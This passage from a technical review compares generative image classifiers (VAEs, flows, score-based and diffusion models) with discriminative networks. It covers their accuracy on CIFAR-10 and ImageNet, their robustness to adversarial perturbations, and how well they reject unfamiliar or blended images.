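OCGAN does better than the VAE in eight of the ten classes, but I would not credit all of that to the codes.

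On CIFAR-10, Perera and colleagues also adopted another method's preprocessing and subtracted the training class's average image from every image. They compared the effects of their method's parts only on MNIST. An average of 0.657 is still far from reliable. They say the method works best when an image shows a single concept, and note that CIFAR-10 objects, unlike those in their other datasets, aren't aligned and appear in very different settings.

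The scores of 0.386 look disastrous for a classifier, since they mean that a VAE trained on automobiles usually scores other images higher than automobiles. They needn't be. This test compares one decoder's scores on two images, whereas a classifier compares two decoders' scores on one image. Suppose the mean squared errors are as follows:

| Decoder | Error on an automobile | Error on a ship |
|---|---|---|
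| Automobile | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Ship | 0.026 | 0.008 |

The automobile decoder fails the one-class test because it reconstructs the ship better than the automobile, perhaps because the ship sits on smooth water under a smooth sky. Yet each image has its lowest error under the decoder for its own class, so a classifier that compared pixel errors across decoders would label both correctly. The VAE's high scores for airplanes and ships fit this pattern. One-class results are therefore better evidence of how well a model rejects unfamiliar images than of how well it chooses labels.

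### Extending ABS to colour images

*E-ABS* (2020), by An Ju and David A. Wagner, extends ABS to more complex images. Ju's thesis describes a method to counter out-of-domain reconstruction that, combined with other extensions, took generative classifiers from robustly recognising simple digits to classifying structured colour images. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, which Schott co-wrote, likewise counts SVHN with MNIST among the datasets where generative classifiers have resisted adversarial examples, but reports that this success had not carried over to more visually complex natural images.

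SVHN may be the easier step because a 7 has roughly the same shape whatever its colour or font, whereas cats have no such fixed outline. Since Ju combined several changes, success on colour images doesn't show how much limiting out-of-domain reconstruction helped.

Ju also analysed out-of-domain reconstruction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and developed a method to address it there. On these datasets, Ju found that the way a classifier measures the similarity between an image and its reconstruction was another obstacle. The thesis presents a new measure that significantly improved generative classifiers on complex images. If this result holds, the use of pixel error was limiting the classifiers, and better control of the decoder would not have been enough.

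### What replacing pixel error costs

*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* offers a similar explanation for the difference between MNIST and photographs. Pixel distance may be a useful measure on MNIST, but it agrees poorly with human perception on natural images.

A natural replacement is to compare features from a neural network φ, which gives a reconstruction score of

−‖φ(x) − φ(μ(z))‖² / (2σ²)

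where μ(z) is the decoder's reconstruction. Such a score can ignore a slight shift of the object or a change in the texture of the grass. But it is no longer a log-likelihood. With a Gaussian over pixels, the constant that makes the density integrate to one is the same for every reconstruction. With feature distance, that constant depends on how many images have features close to those of μ(z), which can differ between a cat and a truck. Leaving it out can bias the comparison between classes, much as the unknown constants did in Du and Mordatch's energy-based models.

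Comparing features instead of pixels also weakens the guarantee against attacks. If changing the pixels by a distance ε can change the features by as much as Lε, the protected distance becomes (d − r)/(2L), with d and r now measured between features. For d − r = 2, the protected distance is 1 when L = 1 but only 0.05 when L = 20. Ordinary training doesn't keep L small, so this change can bring back the vulnerability that ABS was designed to avoid.

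### Letting a discriminative network do the work

A more drastic change is to model features instead of pixels. With this change, the VAEs of van de Ven and colleagues came much closer to the accuracy of discriminative classifiers. Comparing these VAEs with the group's simplest classifier, which uses one Gaussian per class and a covariance shared across classes, indicates how much the VAE contributes.

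| Dataset | Input to the classifier | Gaussian per class | VAE per class | Discriminative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 87.30% | 93.79% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 38.35% | 56.03% | 82.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | Features learned on CIFAR-10 | 44.49% | 49.55% | 54.08% |
| CORe50 | Features learned on ImageNet | 70.80% | 70.81% | 71.85% |

On CORe50, the VAEs are no more accurate than the Gaussians, and with only one sampled code per class their accuracy is much lower, at 61.00%. Van de Ven and colleagues trained on each CORe50 image only once, which may have lowered the VAEs' accuracy, but most of the accuracy on this dataset clearly comes from the features. On CIFAR-100, the VAEs improve accuracy by about 5 points.

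The features in these two experiments came from layers pretrained on other datasets, so those layers had not learned the labels they were later tested on. This makes the result more encouraging than if the features had been learned on the same task. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that features are easier to model than raw images because they are less complex. However, they did not run pixel VAEs on CIFAR-100 or CORe50, so the size of the gain on those datasets is unknown.

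In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) gave their VAE features from a pretrained VGG16 as well as the image, and its decoder has to model both. The table gives accuracy with features from shallower and deeper layers. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they used the larger VGG19.

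| Dataset | Shallower features | Deeper features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.48% | 93.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.11% | 70.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.34% | 69.35% |

Deep Bayes had already reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 features alone, so adding the pixels doesn't seem to help much. On Tiny-ImageNet, extracting the features two convolutional and two dense layers later raises accuracy by 22 points, with a VAE still as the classifier.

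The "causal" part of the model treats an image as the product of its label, any adversarial change (encoded as m), and everything else (encoded as z). Zhao and colleagues extended this design from Deep CAMA, an earlier VAE classifier that stayed below 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in their tests. The causal structure therefore can't explain the jump to 93%, which very probably comes from the pretrained features. Zhao and colleagues did not test their own model without these features, so the features' exact contribution is unknown.

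It is also hard to tell what m contributes. The model was trained only on unaltered images, with m set to zero, and the training objective given for this case omits the network that estimates m. The classifier still draws m from that network at test time.

Under a 30-step attack, the model kept more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at strength 0.05 and about 50% at strength 0.1. Shallower features made it more robust but slightly less accurate. These figures need some caution because Zhao and colleagues followed the evaluation of Li and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues had found deep Bayes much weaker than that evaluation suggested. Zhao and colleagues also say they limited the attack by its L2 norm, with strengths up to 0.2, whereas *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* treats 0.5 as the standard L2 limit on CIFAR-10.

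### Whether the score still describes the image

When features replace pixels, the classifier gives up part of the class-conditional likelihood. For images with whole-number pixel values and a fixed network φ,

p(x|y) = p(φ(x)|y) · p(x|φ(x), y)

A classifier that models only features keeps the first factor and drops the second, which is the probability of this particular image among all those with the same features. Dropping the second factor does not harm the choice of label if the discarded detail is equally probable under every class, but it can matter a great deal for rejecting strange images. If a double exposure of a cat and a dog has the features of an ordinary cat, only the second factor could show that the image is strange.

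The model of Zhao and colleagues scores the pixels, but its density also covers features computed from those pixels. The same information therefore counts twice, and the result isn't p(x|y) for the image alone. They tested accuracy, resistance to attacks and interpretability, but not whether the model gives low likelihoods to images of house numbers or blended photographs.

Ju's thesis ends by combining the two approaches in another way. It models the distribution of images under noise using discriminative models and randomized smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image. This made unprotected models more robust. Here too, the discriminative model supplies some of what the generative classifier was supposed to learn.

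### One model or ten

ABS gives each class its own network, but classes can also share one. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* reports that training one score-based model per class was very unstable and led to considerable overfitting, because each model was trained on only a tenth of the images. A single model with the label as an input avoided this. Van de Ven and colleagues expect that practical VAE classifiers should also share large parts of their networks across classes, which could allow transfer between classes but also cause interference.

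Likelihoods from separately trained models can be comparable enough to classify with, at least for diffusion models and VAR, an autoregressive model. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes an experiment on ten ImageNet classes that used one model for five of the classes and an independently trained model for the other five. Both diffusion models and VAR gave promising results.

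### When a repair identifies a cause

A component of the classifier can contribute to its errors even if replacing that component alone doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose the true evidence favours "cat" by 10 nats, but a poor background reconstruction lowers the cat decoder's log-likelihood by 20 nats and a badly chosen variance lowers it by another 20. The classifier then outputs "dog" by a margin of 30 nats. Fixing either fault alone still leaves "dog" ahead by 10, so each fault looks harmless when tested separately, although fixing both would give the right label.

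Changing several parts of the classifier at once makes it hard to tell which change helped. *Reining in the Deep Generative Models* proposes a robust classifier that introduces the marginal likelihood of the image, drops arbitrary assumptions about the prior, reduces the mismatch between codes and prior, and trains generation and inference together. If such a classifier works, at least one of these changes probably matters, but its success wouldn't show that the mismatch Rosca and colleagues measured was the cause of the original failure. Success with pretrained features is also hard to interpret, because they may bypass a weak pixel model without correcting it.

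Repairs can give more decisive evidence about causes when they remove one failure and leave another. The CIFAR-10 model in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* doesn't favour blended photographs but is still easy to attack, so high likelihoods for blends can't be why this model lacks robustness.

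## Tests with stronger generative models

The classifiers that failed on CIFAR-10 mostly used generative models from 2018 and 2019. Diffusion models have since overtaken VAEs and flows at generating images. If diffusion models classify CIFAR-10 accurately by likelihood alone, the early failures came from weak models and not from the idea of classifying by likelihood. But some of the newer classifiers do not rely on likelihood alone, either in training or when they compare classes, so their success is evidence about a somewhat different method.

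### Score-based generative classifiers

Training a score-based model involves adding Gaussian noise to images in tiny steps until only noise remains. A network learns the score, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Following the score from pure noise produces a new image.

Roland Zimmermann, Lukas Schott and colleagues turned such a model into a classifier in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*. They removed the randomness from the process, which leaves a smooth path from each image x to a noise vector z. The likelihood then follows much as it does for a normalizing flow:

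log p(x|y) = log p(z) + ∫ div f(x(t), t, y) dt

Here f is the velocity along the path at time t, and its divergence, div f, measures how quickly the space around the image expands or shrinks. The integral corresponds to Glow's Jacobian term, which cancelled between classes in class-conditional Glow. In the score-based model, the label enters the network together with the time t and can change the whole path, so both terms can help separate the classes.

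Zimmermann and colleagues trained one network of 67 million parameters on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which took about five days on two GPUs. They used a version of the training loss meant to maximise likelihood and added no classification loss. The classifier reached 3.11 bits per dimension and 95.04% accuracy, compared with 95.42% accuracy for a discriminative Wide-ResNet and 56.8% for Glow trained on likelihood alone.

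This is the clearest evidence that classifying by likelihood can work on CIFAR-10. But a better likelihood doesn't always bring better accuracy. When Zimmermann and colleagues tried a deeper network, the likelihood improved to 3.08 bits per dimension but the accuracy stayed the same.

### Blended images under Glow and under the score-based model

Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the blending experiment, using 500 pairs of images and 24 mixing proportions. The average log-likelihood was lower for the blends than for the original photographs, whereas under Glow it had been slightly higher.

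Several differences between the two models could explain this. Fetaya and colleagues trained their Glow with a classification loss, which the score-based model did not use. This difference is unlikely to be the main reason, because Glow models trained without labels also scored near chance at telling blends from photographs.

The difference in training images is a more promising explanation. A flow trained to maximize likelihood sees only photographs with little or no noise, and its loss does little to control the density it assigns to other inputs. A score-based model is trained on images with every level of noise, so its training directly covers inputs that are not photographs. Blends differ from noisy photographs, though, and nobody has shown that the benefit of this training extends to them.

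Architecture could also matter, because each step of Glow must be easy to invert, which restricts what it can compute. The score network has no such restriction, and its likelihood is better than Glow's by about 0.4 bits per dimension, or roughly 1,300 bits per image. PixelCNN++ also has a better likelihood than Glow and was better at recognising blends, which fits the idea that stronger models handle blends better. To find out which factors matter, someone would have to change the loss, the training noise and the architecture one at a time.

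The two experiments also measured different things. Fetaya and colleagues checked whether every blend of a pair of images passed a rejection threshold, and all of them did. Zimmermann and colleagues report a likelihood curve averaged over pairs. Likelihoods vary so much between photographs that blends could score lower on average than the original photographs while most still passed a threshold.

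The model still assigns misleading likelihoods to other images. When Zimmermann and colleagues blurred the test images, added fog or compressed them as JPEGs, accuracy fell but likelihood rose. They suggest that removing fine detail will raise the likelihood of almost any image, natural or not. A blend of two photographs keeps the edges of both, which may be why its likelihood falls while that of a blurred photograph rises. A threshold on this model's likelihood would therefore tend to accept blurred images just as the classifier begins to mislabel them.

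### Damaged and attacked images

CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The score-based classifier averaged 76.24% accuracy on it, compared with 74.42% for the Wide-ResNet. Without the noise corruptions, the score-based classifier averaged 75.71% and the Wide-ResNet 80.21%. The score-based classifier's small advantage on the full set therefore probably comes from its training on noisy images and not from general robustness. Discriminative networks trained on heavily altered images reach 89% to 92%.

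Zimmermann and colleagues attacked the classifier with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, or with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, and it mislabelled all 216 test images in both cases. They tested so few images because one forward and backward pass through the model took about 90 minutes. Even with this small sample, the classifier's true accuracy under either attack is very probably below 1.5%.

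They discuss, but did not test, the hypothesis that a robust generative classifier needs a short latent code. ABS describes a digit with eight numbers, while the score-based model's noise vector has 3,072, as many as the image itself.

### Flows with a heavier label term

Ardizzone and colleagues kept the normalizing flow and changed its loss to

−log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

where β sets the weight of the label. With β = 1 this is ordinary class-conditional likelihood, up to a constant. They derived the loss from the information bottleneck, a principle by which a network should keep what its input reveals about the label and discard the rest. A flow is invertible and discards nothing, so Ardizzone and colleagues add very faint noise to each image. The flow can then lose information by amplifying the noise until it obscures part of the picture.

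Fetaya and colleagues trained Glow with almost the same classification loss as Ardizzone and colleagues. Multiplying the Glow loss by the number of pixel values and applying Bayes' rule gives β = 3,073, while the main setting of Ardizzone and colleagues is β = 3,072. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with the architecture fixed. The last column is the average AUROC for rejecting four kinds of unfamiliar image with a typicality test.

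| Label weight β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (image term only) | Not applicable | 4.80 | 0.745 |
| 1 (ordinary likelihood) | 38.25% | 4.81 | 0.739 |
| 3,072 | 89.73% | 5.25 | 0.688 |
| Infinite (label term only) | 91.28% | 17.27 | 0.613 |

Changing the weight alone raises accuracy by 51 points, so this architecture was already capable of separating the classes, but ordinary likelihood training didn't make it do so. The classifier with β = 3,072 is only 4 points behind a comparable ResNet, at 93.49%, and its confidence matches its accuracy much better. However, it loses about 1,400 bits of likelihood per image, and its rejection is somewhat worse.

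On the hardest rejection test, ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, all four versions scored about 0.55, barely above chance. When generating frogs, the model produced only textures, which suggests that it recognises frogs by texture and has not learned their shape.

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) scales the method up to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using images of 150,528 values each. Its β weights the label term against the image term, which is averaged over all those values, so even β = 1 gives the label far more weight than ordinary likelihood does.

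| Label weight β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 2.59 |
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 |
| Infinite | 76.27% | 47.01 |

Mackowiak and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 77.40% with about half the computation. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* lists the 67.30% among its CIFAR-10 results, but it is an ImageNet figure. Every gain in accuracy makes the likelihood worse, and at β = 32 the flow needs almost nine times as many bits as one trained without labels. Although this kind of classifier is generative in form, its densities describe images poorly. Mackowiak and colleagues found that it could detect unfamiliar and attacked images. However, it was not immune to attacks and did not generalise better to changed data, although earlier work on simpler datasets had suggested that it would.

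### How a diffusion classifier works

A diffusion classifier takes a diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class and uses it in reverse, to find which class best explains a given image. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Pick a noise level t and draw random Gaussian noise ε.
2. Mix the noise into the image, x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases.
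3. Give the network the noisy image and a candidate label, have it predict the noise, and record the squared error. Repeat for every label.
4. Go back to the first step with a new noise level and new noise, many times over, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

The correct label should help the network predict the image beneath the noise. If the picture is a blurry brown shape, the label "deer" makes it easier to predict where the legs are, and so to separate the deer from the noise.

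Every label has to be scored on the same noise. Suppose one draw gives errors of 0.410 for cat and 0.412 for dog, and a harder draw gives 0.655 and 0.658. Cat has the slightly lower error both times. If cat had been scored only on the harder draw and dog only on the easier one, dog's error would have been lower by 0.243. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that even thousands of separate draws per class could not reliably tell classes apart, while the differences on shared noise were far more consistent.

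### Why the weighting of noise levels matters

The average error is related to a likelihood bound, but it isn't the bound itself. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, write the bound as

log p(x|y) ≥ −Σ w_t E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖² + C

with weights w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t) / σ_{t+1}³. Here σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise and h is the network's guess at the clean image.

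An error in the predicted noise becomes σ_t times as large in the guessed image, so the squared noise error gets a weight of about (σ_{t+1} − σ_t) / σ_{t+1}. This weight depends only on the relative increase in noise, so the noise levels from 0.002 to 0.02 together count as much as those from 0.2 to 2. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.002 is about half a step between adjacent values of the 256 brightness levels. The strict bound therefore puts much of its weight on noise too faint to see, where the network's errors concern fine grain rather than the picture's content.

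Most diffusion models drop these weights and count every time step equally because this makes the generated images look better. With the usual schedules, this also shifts the emphasis towards stronger noise, which plausibly helps classification. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classified pictures of cat and dog breeds at a single noise level, accuracy was highest at a medium level, which hides the fine texture but leaves much of the shape. Averaging over evenly spaced levels was even more accurate.

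On ImageNet, equal weights gave 77.5% accuracy and the variational bound gave 71.6%. At a higher resolution, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%. The comparison is confounded because the noise predictor was trained with equal weights, and a network may do best on the score it was trained for. The score-based classifier trained for likelihood got 95% on CIFAR-10, so equal weights can't be essential there.

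Many diffusion classifiers also depart from pixel likelihood because their models add noise to a compressed version of the image. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used two such models, Stable Diffusion and the ImageNet model, so the models' errors don't measure the likelihood of the pixels. For Stable Diffusion, they also chose between squared and absolute errors separately for each dataset.

### Accuracy and computing cost

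Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images with 88.5% accuracy using Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. They used only the class names and did no training on CIFAR-10. CLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions, scored 75.6% in its ResNet-50 version, and the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 97.3%. The CIFAR-10 test images would have been too low in resolution to pass the filter on Stable Diffusion's training data. But because the model was trained on a vast number of other pictures, its result can't be compared directly with those of VAEs trained on 50,000 images.

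The ImageNet comparison is fairer, since all the models were trained only on ImageNet. The diffusion classifier's accuracy was 79.1%, between that of a ResNet-101 (77.7%) and the best vision transformer tested (81.2%). On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, it scored 30.2%, while the best discriminative model scored 20.8%. It had no such advantage on two other altered versions of ImageNet.

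This takes a lot of computing. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues save time by testing every class briefly, dropping the worst, and testing the rest more thoroughly. Even then, Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image, so 10,000 images would take nearly four months on a single GPU.

### Attacks on diffusion classifiers

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier built from an existing CIFAR-10 diffusion model and reports how the classifier performed under attack. It also reports tests of a second version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which first adjusts each image by up to 8/255 per pixel value to raise its likelihood without regard to class. The table gives the results on 512 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little. The adversarially trained network's training set included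 images generated by a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.78 |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |

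Although the score-based classifier and the diffusion classifier both rely on networks that remove noise, they differ greatly, probably because only the diffusion classifier averages over many noisy copies of the image. A change to the image that is much smaller than the noise has a limited effect on that average. The score-based classifier follows one path from the exact image, so a tiny change can cause an error. Chen and colleagues (2024) used the averaging to prove that the diffusion classifier's class probabilities can't change faster than a fixed rate as the image changes.

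The guarantee that follows directly from the proof is weak, covering changes with an average L2 norm of only 0.156. Chen and colleagues (2024) strengthened it by adapting the classifier to noisy images and taking a vote over many noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, this version has 91.2% clean accuracy and is guaranteed to classify 70.7% of images correctly after any change with an L2 norm below 0.5. Voting also works with discriminative networks, so this kind of guarantee isn't specific to likelihood-based classifiers.

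Much of the Robust Diffusion Classifier's resistance comes from its first stage, which adjusts the input. When Chen and colleagues (2023) put the same adjustment in front of an ordinary discriminative network, that network kept 71.68% accuracy under the L∞ attack, only 4 points less than the full classifier. The attack used approximate gradients through the adjustment, because computing them exactly was feasible only with one adjustment step instead of five. With one step, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one. This suggests that the approximation didn't weaken the attack much, but the exact attack wasn't run on the full classifier.

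Chen and colleagues (2023) also calculated that an optimal diffusion model would resist every attack they tried. But they define "optimal" as having the lowest possible loss on the training and test images together. Such a model has in effect memorised the test images with their correct labels, so it is unsurprising that it also classifies slightly altered copies correctly. The result is therefore little evidence of how robust a model that has to generalise would be.

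The robustness did not bring better rejection of unfamiliar images. Both the bound and the likelihood of the diffusion model could be used to distinguish normal CIFAR-10 images from ones with Gaussian noise or blur, but they were less reliable for images with fog or frost.

### Equal losses and unequal accuracy

The most informative result in the 2023 paper comes from a failed experiment. To save time, Chen and colleagues changed the last layer of the network so that it predicted the noise for all ten classes at once. The new network had almost the same number of parameters, training and validation losses, and image quality (an FID of about 3.1 for both) as the usual design, but it reached only 60% accuracy as a classifier.

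They found out why by comparing the network's internal features. In the usual design, the label enters early and the features differ between classes. In the new design, all classes share the same features until the last layer, and the ten predictions were nearly the same. The new design closely resembles the PixelCNN++ of Fetaya and colleagues, where the label only selected an output curve and accuracy was 25%.

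This is also expected because the label accounts for only a small share of the loss, so two models can differ greatly in how well they use the label and still have losses that look the same on a graph.

Chen and colleagues then trained the new network with a discriminative loss. It reached 91.79% accuracy on the training images and 82.48% on the test images, but it had no robustness and generated pictures that looked like noise. They finally succeeded by training it to copy a normal diffusion model's predictions for every class.

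### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from CIFAR-10 to larger and more practical image sets. Some of these contain misleading clues. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the kind of bird, and a classifier that relies on it fails on the exceptions. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, from December 2025, Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak tested whether generative classifiers do better when such a clue no longer predicts the class. They trained diffusion models from scratch with standard settings and compared them with ResNets. In the table, "changed data" means either the group of images with the lowest accuracy or images from a new source, depending on the dataset.

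| Dataset | ResNet, usual data | ResNet, changed data | Diffusion, usual data | Diffusion, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

The diffusion classifier does better on changed data every time, and larger ResNets did not close the gap, although on CelebA it beats the best specialised training method by only half a point. Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation is that a discriminative network stops learning once the background predicts most labels, while a generative model also has to account for the bird.

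This complicates the idea that background detail only hurts generative classifiers. Modeling everything uses capacity, but it also keeps the model from ignoring the object. In a small experiment with artificial Gaussian data, however, this advantage depended on how consistent the true class feature was. A simple generative classifier beat logistic regression when the feature's standard deviation was 0.15 and lost to it when the standard deviation was 0.6. If this carries over to photographs, generative classifiers should do best on classes whose members look alike.

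Each of these diffusion models took about three days to train on one GPU. Running them is the bigger problem, and Li, Kumar and Pathak call the amount of computation currently needed to classify images "impractically high". *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) adapts a diffusion model to recognise facial expressions and reports that extra margin-based training improves its accuracy, speed and robustness to changed data. Even a strong diffusion model therefore seems to benefit from a loss aimed at classification.

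The recent detectors of Ding and colleagues and of Kim and Yoon rely on pretrained networks, rather than pixel likelihood alone, to reject unfamiliar images.

### Better models or a different objective

The score-based classifier is the strongest evidence for the view that better models fix low accuracy. It was trained without giving the label extra weight, it compares likelihoods in the ordinary way, and its accuracy nearly matches that of a discriminative network. Li, Kumar and Pathak also report that a diffusion model's accuracy rose as its validation loss fell during training on CelebA. When a model overfitted on Waterbirds, its validation loss and accuracy got worse together.

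Diffusion models also weaken two common explanations for the failure of VAEs, their use of a lower bound and their use of squared error. The diffusion bound is itself a weighted sum of squared errors, much like the reconstruction term of a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, so neither feature alone rules out good accuracy. The models differ in the information the network starts with. An ABS decoder has to reconstruct the background from a short code, while a diffusion network receives the noisy background itself under every label, so its errors there are probably similar for all classes and mostly cancel.

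For flows, the evidence suggests that the training objective limits classification accuracy. Ardizzone and colleagues raised accuracy from 38% to 90% by changing one number in the loss. The likelihood got worse as accuracy rose, so the gain did not come from a better density model.

The two explanations are compatible if "better" means making better use of the label rather than having a higher overall likelihood. The likelihood-trained PixelCNN++ had 3.05 bits per dimension, slightly better than the score-based classifier's 3.11, but its accuracy was 70 percentage points lower. A heavier label term forces a model to use the label, and feeding the label into every stage of a capable network seems to have much the same effect without the extra weight.

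It is still unclear how much reweighting the noise levels adds. One could test this by training the same diffusion network twice, once with the strict bound and once with equal weights, and classifying with each network's own weighting. None of these studies did that, and none trained a modern class-conditional VAE on CIFAR-10 to see whether it would improve as much as the other families have.
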